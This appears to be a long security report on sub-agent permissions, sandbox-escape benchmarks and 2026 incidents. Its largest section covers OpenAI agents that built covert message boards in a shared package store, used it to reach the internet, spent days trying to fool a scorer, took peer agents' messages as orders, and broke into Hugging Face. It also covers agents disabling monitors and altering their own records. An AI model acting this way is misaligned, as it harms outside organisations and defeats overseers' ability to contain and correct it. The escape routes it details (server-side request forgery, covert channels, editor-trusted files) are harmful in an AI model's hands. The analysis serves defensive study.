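OpenClaw now removes more tools from sub-agents than the audited version did. Its *Sub-agent tool policy* lists control of the central server, scheduled jobs and direct messages to other sessions among the removed tools. A child usually inherits its parent's restrictions, but an operator can make an exception. In the documentation's example, an intake agent that may not run commands or edit files hands work to a coding agent that may do both. This deliberate departure from attenuation keeps the shell away from the agent that talks to outsiders, but an outsider who misleads the intake agent could turn the coding agent into a confused deputy.

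Claude Code reads the roles of custom sub-agents from text files, some of which are in the project. According to Anthropic, it detects changes to these files within seconds and uses the new version for the next delegation. Unless something else protects the files, an agent that can edit them can change a sub-agent's instructions and tool list before the sub-agent starts. Claude Code guards against one version of this problem by ignoring certain settings in sub-agents that come with plugins, including their permission mode and tool servers.

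#### Depth and number

Codex's default limits allow only a small, flat group of sub-agents. According to *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026), a sub-agent at the maximum depth gets an error if it tries to spawn another, and requests above the thread limit wait in a queue. Codex originally spawned sub-agents only when the user asked. In June 2026, *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) described an additional mode in which Codex can decide to spawn them itself, within the same limits.

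OpenClaw's limits apply to each agent separately, so with five children per agent and five levels, one main agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents active at once. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* confirms that its caps on simultaneous runs do not limit the total on the central server. The audited version withheld the spawning tool from sub-agents by default, but the current version gives it to them down to the fourth level. Ordinary children start with a fresh context at every level, which should slow the spread of a planted instruction, but a larger tree has more agents that the instruction could reach.

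#### Stopping and correcting a child

OpenClaw's current rules would forbid what BTC Reporter did. A sub-agent may inspect only the children it controls, and an agent needs authority over a run to cancel it. Cancelling an agent also cancels its descendants, which closes the gap that the audit's formula leaves for grandchildren. However, children keep running after their parent finishes or times out unless an operator explicitly says they should stop.

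OpenClaw now partly addresses stale context too. If a user fully resets the parent's conversation, OpenClaw cancels the parent's unfinished sub-agents. Any child that survives from before the reset loses its inherited access to stored memory until the parent spawns it again. But if the user only corrects one instruction mid-conversation, the child keeps its copy of the old one, and the parent or the operator has to send it the correction or stop it.

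## Tests of whether agents can leave a sandbox

Limits on what a sub-agent inherits matter only if the sub-agent can't escape its own sandbox. In 2026, researchers tested sandboxes by asking agents to escape from containers and virtual machines. Others found that a coding agent can affect the host without escaping.

### Containers with a known weakness

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent tries to escape from a container. The researchers are from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They deliberately put a known weakness in each task. Four tasks involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across machines (not an orchestrator agent), with faults such as an account that has too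 many permissions. Eight involve the runtime, which starts and runs each container, and mostly use unsafe settings or excessive privileges. Six involve the kernel, and most of these use published flaws that are fixed in up-to-date systems.

Each test has four steps:

1. The researchers start a virtual machine and save a secret string in a file on it.
2. They start the container inside the virtual machine and run all the agent's commands in the container.
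3. They tell the agent that it is in a container and must read the file, but not which weakness is present.
4. The agent succeeds if it submits the exact string.

The virtual machine serves as the container's host, so an agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, separated from real systems.

The test conditions favour the agent. In most tasks it has full administrative rights inside the container, nobody monitors it, and the instructions describe the work as authorized security research. The success rates therefore measure how often agents escape when they are asked to and a weakness is certain to exist. How often an agent would get out of a well-maintained container, and whether it would try, remain untested here.

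### Success by model and difficulty

An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need, from under 10 minutes at level 1 to up to two hours at level 5. Each model attempted each task five times. The first group of models could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and models released later could use 100 million.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
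|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
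| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Three of the first models tested escaped on every attempt at levels 1 and 2. The weaknesses at these levels are mostly configuration mistakes, which Marchand and colleagues describe as typical of developer tools and hastily built prototypes. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once. AISI's summary of the first results, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, is therefore out of date where it says that no model solved the hardest tasks.

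Part of the improvement may come from the later models' token budget, which was 40 times as large. The difficulty ratings are an imperfect guide to which tasks are hard for models. Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, although level 4 has only two tasks, so a few attempts can change its score considerably.

A low score may reflect unwillingness more than inability. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues suggest that recent training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failures and used refusal language in about 46% of its attempts, often to ask for authorization. An attacker who overcame that reluctance might succeed more often. Other benchmarks measure willingness more directly. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, agents tested on RedCode, which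 has more than 4,000 test cases, were more likely to reject risky operating-system actions than subtly faulty code.

During development, models also found four unintended shortcuts around the planned weaknesses. Two used default login details that still worked on the virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. Although the researchers were building a containment test, they initially missed all four shortcuts, which they later closed.

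### Larger budgets and pooled effort

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts in the first round cost about a dollar. The trend describes the tasks taken together, and an agent may fail every attempt to exploit a particular weakness until it has enough tokens for some minimum amount of work.

In some tasks, the successful attempts all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that one long attempt is better than many short ones. In others, successful attempts ranged from short searches to long ones, so many agents working in parallel should do well. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of escaping on each attempt. In a benchmark that allows five attempts, it would fail all five 59% of the time, and its recorded escape rate would be zero. Yet if 50 such agents each made one independent attempt, at least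 one would escape 99.5% of the time. Attempts by copies of one model would not be fully independent.

Marchand and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 hints that named the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models succeeded much more often with a hint than without one. With larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. In a group, the first agent to find a weakness could give the others such a hint. The experiment tested only single agents, so it did not measure how often a group that shares discoveries would succeed.

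In the longer runs, agents sometimes failed because they crashed their own sandboxes while trying to escape. Crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and for between 47% and 65% of the failures of the other three later models in the table. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. This is reasonable for one agent, but if a thousand agents work in separate sandboxes, a crash stops only one of them, and the others can avoid the method that caused it if they learn about it. An operator could still benefit from treating an unexplained crash as a possible escape attempt and pausing the whole group.

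### Virtual machines under attack

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker containers as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends virtual machines as a minimum, with containers inside them. Dinaburg reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) that a virtual machine may not be enough either.

Dinaburg, who works at Trail of Bits, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. It succeeded three times. The first escape used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After he installed every available update, the model used public flaws that the update system had not yet fixed or that nobody had classed as security problems. He then rebuilt the virtual machine software from its newest source code, and the model found several undisclosed flaws.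 The model worked for hours with little guidance, and Dinaburg mainly restarted the host when it froze.

This was one person's test on one machine, and it gives no success rate. His virtual machine was also a general-purpose one, which exposes more code to attack than a microVM such as Firecracker. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Dinaburg's warning that even giving a virtual machine a display adds code an agent can exploit. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but vulnerabilities remained. There is less systematic evidence about microVMs and other stronger designs. *AI Code Sandboxes* noted in June 2026 that no benchmark equivalent to SandboxEscapeBench covered gVisor or Firecracker.

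Dinaburg's result also raises a problem for the benchmark, which relies on a virtual machine to hold any agent that leaves its container. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than the target, because otherwise an agent may find the environment easier to attack. If a model can leave a fully updated virtual machine, the benchmark's environment may not meet that condition, and testers would need a stronger outer barrier or a separate machine with nothing valuable on it.

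### Escapes that leave the sandbox intact

An agent can get out of a sandbox without defeating the kernel if a program outside the sandbox will act for it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways to cross the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The three researchers work at Pillar Security, which sells a product that monitors this kind of activity.

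| Weakness | Findings | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| A list of forbidden operations leaves out some dangerous ones | 1 | Antigravity |
| A program outside the sandbox runs or obeys files in the project | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) |
| A list of safe commands checks only the command's name | 1 | Codex |
| The agent can contact a privileged service on the host | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |

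In the most common weakness, the agent only writes a file in the project folder, which its policy allows. Later, the code editor or one of its extensions reads the file and runs a program that the file specifies. The editor is outside the sandbox and has the developer's own permissions. Editors have long used project files for instructions on how to build and test software, and their makers assumed that a person had written those files.

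Cohen and colleagues divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs on the host later do with what it wrote. A policy that covers only the first two layers can work as designed and still leave the host exposed. NVIDIA's advice to protect configuration files inside the workspace addresses part of the third layer, but operators have to know which files the host's programs trust.

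The vendors fixed five of the seven findings. Google downgraded the two in Antigravity because it judged them hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a project with planted instructions. Google's objection concerns how likely an attack is, but developers do open unfamiliar projects, and the sandbox exists partly for cases where planted instructions succeed.

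### One agent's file, another agent's instruction

The program outside the sandbox can be another agent. Suppose a coding agent and a testing agent have separate sandboxes. The coder may write a build script but has no credentials, while the tester may run scripts and has a token for a test server. If the coder follows a planted instruction and adds a line that uses the token to the script, the tester becomes a confused deputy when it runs the script, even though neither agent has left its sandbox.

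The danger is greatest when an agent passes work to another agent with more permissions. If the tester had no more access than the coder, it would add little to what the script could already do.

An agent is also harder to protect than a code editor. An editor runs or takes settings from only certain files in certain formats, so its maker can list them and ask the user to approve changes. An agent that tests code, however, might act on a sentence in a code comment, an error message or a log. Blocking changes to configuration files would not prevent this.

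Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the agent's own policy where possible, and recording whether the user, the project or the agent created each file. With several agents, the record would need to show which agent wrote each file. The harness could then treat the two agents as a composite principal and run the coder's script with only the permissions both agents hold, although the script might fail if it legitimately needed the test server.

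### Grading a sandbox

"Sandboxed" can describe anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine, so several people have tried to grade sandboxes. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) scores each of seven layers of defence from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means no enforcement, 1 means the agent's program can ignore the limit, 2 means other software enforces the limit, and 3 means the kernel enforces it in a way the program cannot undo. A score of 4 means structural enforcement, where the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox. A second scale, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an operator can adjust each control.

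No product scores well on every layer, so the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score for each layer. Its example combines E2B, a service that runs agents in Firecracker microVMs, with a policy tool called Warden.

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
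| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Credentials | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Control of harmful actions | None | 2 | 2 |
| Logging and audit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains how the taxonomy applies these scores to threats. Protection against data theft requires a score of at least 2 for files, network and credentials. E2B alone fails because it scores 1 for credentials, but E2B combined with Warden passes because the combination takes the higher of the two products' scores. This makes sense only if the stronger product covers every route. E2B scores 1 because the agent can read secrets from its environment, and adding Warden would not help if the operator left the same secrets there.

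The scores need checking because, according to TechRadar, the project inferred nearly all of them from documentation, although it provides a program for testing a real sandbox. The taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and its audit score does not measure how quickly a person learns of a problem. Dinaburg's escapes are also a reason not to treat a high isolation score as permanent. *AI Code Sandboxes* compares sandbox software on its history of flaws and how fast its makers fix them, which is more relevant to the weakness behind his second escape.

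### What the score misses in a group

An operator might run two agents in identical sandboxes, each of which can contact a package store. The agents could have separate stores or share one to which both can upload. Every layer gets the same score either way, but with a shared store, one agent can upload a package that runs in the other's sandbox. Although the taxonomy lists movement to other systems as a threat, its network layer scores only what a sandbox can contact, not who else can change what the sandbox finds there.

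*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies one piece of shared infrastructure in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as both the channel between sandboxes and the agents' way out. TechRadar tentatively gave that environment a 2 for its network boundary. The score would have been the same if each sandbox had had its own copy of that infrastructure.

To grade a group, an operator would have to score the shared services as well as the sandboxes, and record who can read from and write to each one. The higher-score rule would not apply to a group, because a secret is only as safe as the least protected route to it. If two agents share a token and one can leak it, the other's stronger credential protection does not keep the token safe, even if both sandboxes are strong.

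Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports on tests in which OpenAI asked agents in separate microVMs on the same host to exchange made-up secrets. The agents had no permitted network connection or shared writable files, but they communicated through timing effects in the processor, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. They also found channels through shared storage, competition for processor time and a shared store of security certificates. In most of the tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or gave them a protocol, and most of the channels were slow.

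## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

OpenAI asked the agents to communicate in those tests, but between May and July 2026, agents in its training runs and evaluations communicated unprompted through a package store they all used. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended these agents to work alone, so the case shows how isolation between agents can fail when their sandboxes share a service.

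Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents wrote to each other and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

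### A container for each run

OpenAI gave each run (one agent's attempt at one task) its own container with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. Separate controls governed the container's network access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. In a fraction of runs, OpenAI gave the model a tool for delegating work to other agents and exchanging messages with them.

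Agents often need to install software packages, but OpenAI did not want the containers to contact public registries, so it hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet, kept copies and passed them to the containers. Many containers logged in with the same credential. Some could also read web pages through a central cache.

OpenAI says these controls addressed the risks of uncontrolled outbound traffic, access to forbidden destinations, and poor records of what each model did on the network. These risks all concern traffic between an agent and the outside world, not contact between agents. But the containers shared a store that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, JFrog did not design to keep its users' activity separate. If OpenAI had listed what each part of this system could influence, it would have found paths from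 any agent through the store to other agents and to the internet.

### The first message board

Agents wrote files to the store as early as 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it referred to documents on Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept trying and eventually attacked Artifactory to get online. The attack failed but left a file in the store.

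On 12 May, another agent needed a file from a protein database that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in the store that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents came across notes like this one. Over time, more agents added their own notes and used the store as a message board.

The agents did not need to exploit a software flaw to use this board. They wrote and read notes with the shared credential that OpenAI had issued for installing packages. The design relied on the package service carrying nothing but packages between its users. The notes were in plain English, so any agent that found one could read it.

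### Internet access and the missed warnings

On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to fetch material from the internet for them. They used server-side request forgery, which makes a server send requests the attacker cannot send directly. Artifactory had internet access to download packages, but the agents had none, so it became their confused deputy. OpenAI had assumed that a container without internet access would stay offline even if it could contact an online service. Lampson's rule of transitivity would have required OpenAI either to confine Artifactory too or to have good reason to trust it.

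OpenAI writes that the agents relied partly on information from the message board, but in its timeline, the first explicit exchange of the technique is on 26 June. It is therefore unclear how much the board contributed to the first success.

An internal team noticed the message board activity and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the warning did not lead to a wider response. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights with the shared credential. OpenAI had assumed that a credential with limited permissions would stay limited.

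On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port scan on the research network. Responders traced the scan to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. That advice was safe only if the activity stayed inside the research environment, but agents had already reached the internet a month earlier.

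The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and made it unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and plugins that let agents run commands on the store. They took the store offline and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. They also withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

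The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered, although other staff had noticed the board at least twice. The leaders treated the incident as a break-in to one server and assumed that repairing it would be enough, even though the agents still shared the server and had a reason to use it.

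### A new board within three days

The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents reached the internet through it at 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board later that day. This time they wrote messages as directory names, which other agents could read by listing the store's contents.

Withdrawing the shared credential did not prevent the second board, because the agents could create directories without it. Wijk and colleagues explain that creating directories required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so the second board does not seem to have required a software flaw either. Attenuating the agents' permissions would not have closed the channel, since their work required the permission they used. The agents also found several other places in Artifactory to leave messages, and sometimes exchanged files through outside services.

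The two reports give different times for the new board. OpenAI dates the first directory message to 16:01 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00, and mention a smaller board in another part of the store that was active by 17:00. Both times may refer to the same agent, since Wijk and colleagues write that the agent that started the main board learned to create directories about seven hours before it used one to ask for help.

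Training may also partly explain the quick return. Most of the agents on the board ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model while the first board and the internet access existed. Erasing the store removed the old messages, but not any habits that training had put into the model's weights.

The main board began with a request for help from an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so most of them never joined.

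### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the benchmark without its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capability.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they were allowed more reasoning. The agents rarely gave up, so a large reasoning budget gave an agent with an impossible task more time to look for a way around it.

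Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The share of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved was smaller than that. Either the estimate is too high or models had obtained some of the flags in other ways, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the programs. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. The agents spent days trying to fool this check. OpenAI's version did not include it, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

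This mistaken belief also gave the agents a common goal, because a way to deceive the scorer would help every agent on the board, while a solution to one task would help only the agents with that task.

### Division of labour

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 arrived. The new agent had a much larger remaining budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of research notes and left the project to it. The new agent became an orchestrator, although it had not spawned any of the agents that worked for it.

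It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board during its active periods, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. A framework that lets only a parent give orders to its children would not have detected this hierarchy, because it existed only in the messages.

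Some agents looked for exploits, others searched for credentials, and others coordinated the work. They set up personal mailboxes, assigned owners to shared files, and posted "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop one another. These conventions worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none objected. Agents also overwrote each other's files and ignored requests to pause.

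After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but there was no independent proof of who that sender was. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Some agents that had little budget left, or that believed the scorer would fail them anyway, volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, so that the others could learn from the failures. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

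### The intrusion, 11 to 13 July

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it got online by exploiting Artifactory. The design relied on these controls to contain an agent that escaped its sandbox, but they made an exception for Artifactory.

The same day, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. It ran CyberGym, a benchmark related to ExploitGym, and the agents used it as a relay for reaching other sites. Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its own platform. The attack on Hugging Face followed:

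1. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed in a public dataset. It posted them on the board.
2. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private files, including credentials for the company's production systems. Other agents reproduced the attack, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in.
3. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Another built a tool that let agents control such servers remotely.
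4. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one server process to administrator-level or host-level access in several of the company's clusters.
5. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off their access.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

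By one count, about 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the shared board for at least four hours beforehand. Giving each run its own container limits the damage only if a discovery stays with the agent that made it. Here, an agent that had never looked for a credential could copy one from the board and use it.

Activity dropped sharply at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents, including all the leading coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but they do not know what it was. It is therefore hard to say how much further the intrusion would have gone before Hugging Face shut it down.

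### How agents adopted one another's goals

OpenAI had given each agent its own task and expected it to pursue only that task, but requests from other agents on the board began to compete with the original instructions. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it recognised that its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and carried on, although neither had any authority over Hugging Face's systems. Under trust by rank, it should have treated the message as information from a peer rather than as an order.

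These agents were misaligned rather than compromised, because no outside attacker was involved. But an agent that abandons its task because of a message on a board behaves much like one that has been prompt-injected.

Following orders explains only part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its peak, and an agent could have several reasons.

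| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore opportunistically | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most of the agents thus expected to gain something for their own tasks, though they rarely had a clear idea how. Their reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

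A few agents refused to take part, and others objected to particular tactics. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner from the hijacked application, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did. An operator relying on the agents to monitor each other would have received no warning.

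OpenAI believes the habit of communicating generalised from its multi-agent training. Models that train with the collaboration tool learn that working with other agents is useful, and may then look for partners in runs without it. In the cases OpenAI found, an agent typically wrote a note to shared infrastructure as a form of memory or to test a system. Another agent came across the note, inferred that others were present and started to reply.

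OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning in one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but there is a simpler one. If notes from other agents helped a model finish tasks, training would have rewarded using them whether or not the model had ever used the collaboration tool. A comparison with a model trained without the tool would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

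### Detection on 19 and 20 July

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Those agents had meanwhile returned to OpenAI's infrastructure, where they regained administrator control of Artifactory on 13 July through another previously unknown flaw. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to become administrators themselves. The effects of the earlier run therefore continued after it ended, because agents that had never been in contact with the earlier ones could get their permissions through Artifactory. Agents also broke out of an Artifactory container that day and gained administrator access to an OpenAI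 research cluster.

An alert about unusual account activity on 19 July finally led OpenAI to stop the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. It then removed Artifactory from the environment and disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

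OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but the monitors did not cover these evaluations. The company claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, it used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so a test on the same incident probably overstates how well the monitors would detect a new one.

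### Two accounts of the same agents

Public accounts of the incident changed considerably between July and August. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and did not mention a message board. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the company was still investigating. The August reports described a large group of agents that had recruited one another, which calls for different defences from those needed against a single determined model.

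The August reports also differ from each other, partly because they cover different ground.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main evidence | The company's own logs, training runs and evaluations | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board |
| Main motive for the attack | To find solutions to the tasks | To learn how the scorer worked |
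| Origins in training | Covered | Out of scope |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | Covered | Mostly out of scope |

Accounts of the agents' motives disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI also describes agents that already had the correct flag and kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents that joined at the peak, and that solutions or other agents' records were the main motive for about 30%. They add that these motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal information about both the scorer and the solution.

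OpenAI had an obvious interest in how its own report presented the incident. Wijk and colleagues were more independent, but OpenAI set the conditions for their work. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI chose the dates, could remove any non-public information from their report, and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

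Their first 285 or so transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity. After they reported this gap, OpenAI supplied a larger set that brought the share to just over 90%.

They also depended on AI to read the material, because most of the transcripts were extremely long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They cannot rule out that it deliberately misled them. Some of the agents also altered parts of their own records.

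The figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages, because they depend on a model's judgement. The count of about 1,200 agents comes from a simple text search for transcripts that mentioned the board, and the message count comes mainly from matching text patterns.

OpenAI also claims that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from one of the company's products. This comes from OpenAI's own tests, which it calls preliminary. It names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, and it does not give the number of runs. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the result.

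Even a real 100-fold reduction might not prevent such an attack by a group this size. If it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and it took only one agent to find the 14 credentials and post them for the rest. The reduction might also be larger or smaller in a group than in tests of separate agents, because each agent that joined made the board more useful to the next.

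## Other incidents and field observations

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted against outsiders or their own operators' controls. In most of the others, each agent worked alone. In two of them, agents found and used what other agents had left behind, even though their operators had meant to keep them separate.

Three of the companies' disclosures involve Irregular, a firm that tests how well AI models can hack. The last case in the table involves Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, and Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

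| Case (2026) | Intended boundary | What failed | Agents | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, disclosed in July | No internet access | A misconfiguration left the connection open | Six separate runs | Anthropic and Irregular |
| Google, May | Systems within the test | The same fault, according to Irregular | No group reported | Google and Irregular |
| Meta, disclosed in August | Systems within the test | The same fault, according to Irregular | No group reported | Meta and Irregular |
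| OpenAI, 20 September | Restricted network access | Domain name lookups carried traffic to a chatbot | One | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 3 and 6 October | Monitoring of the agents' work | The agents could switch off the monitors | Two, in separate jobs | OpenAI |
| AISI, July | A virtual machine with open internet access | The agents used that access against outsiders | 10 runs, some of them linked through GitHub | AISI |
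| Trajectory Labs, October | At first the open web, later a copy of one website | Gaps in the network filters, and a shared package cache | About 40 | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |

### Agents on their own

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model broke into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The prompt described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

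In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the target's name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The shared name explains why all four runs attacked the same company without any contact between them. In another run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

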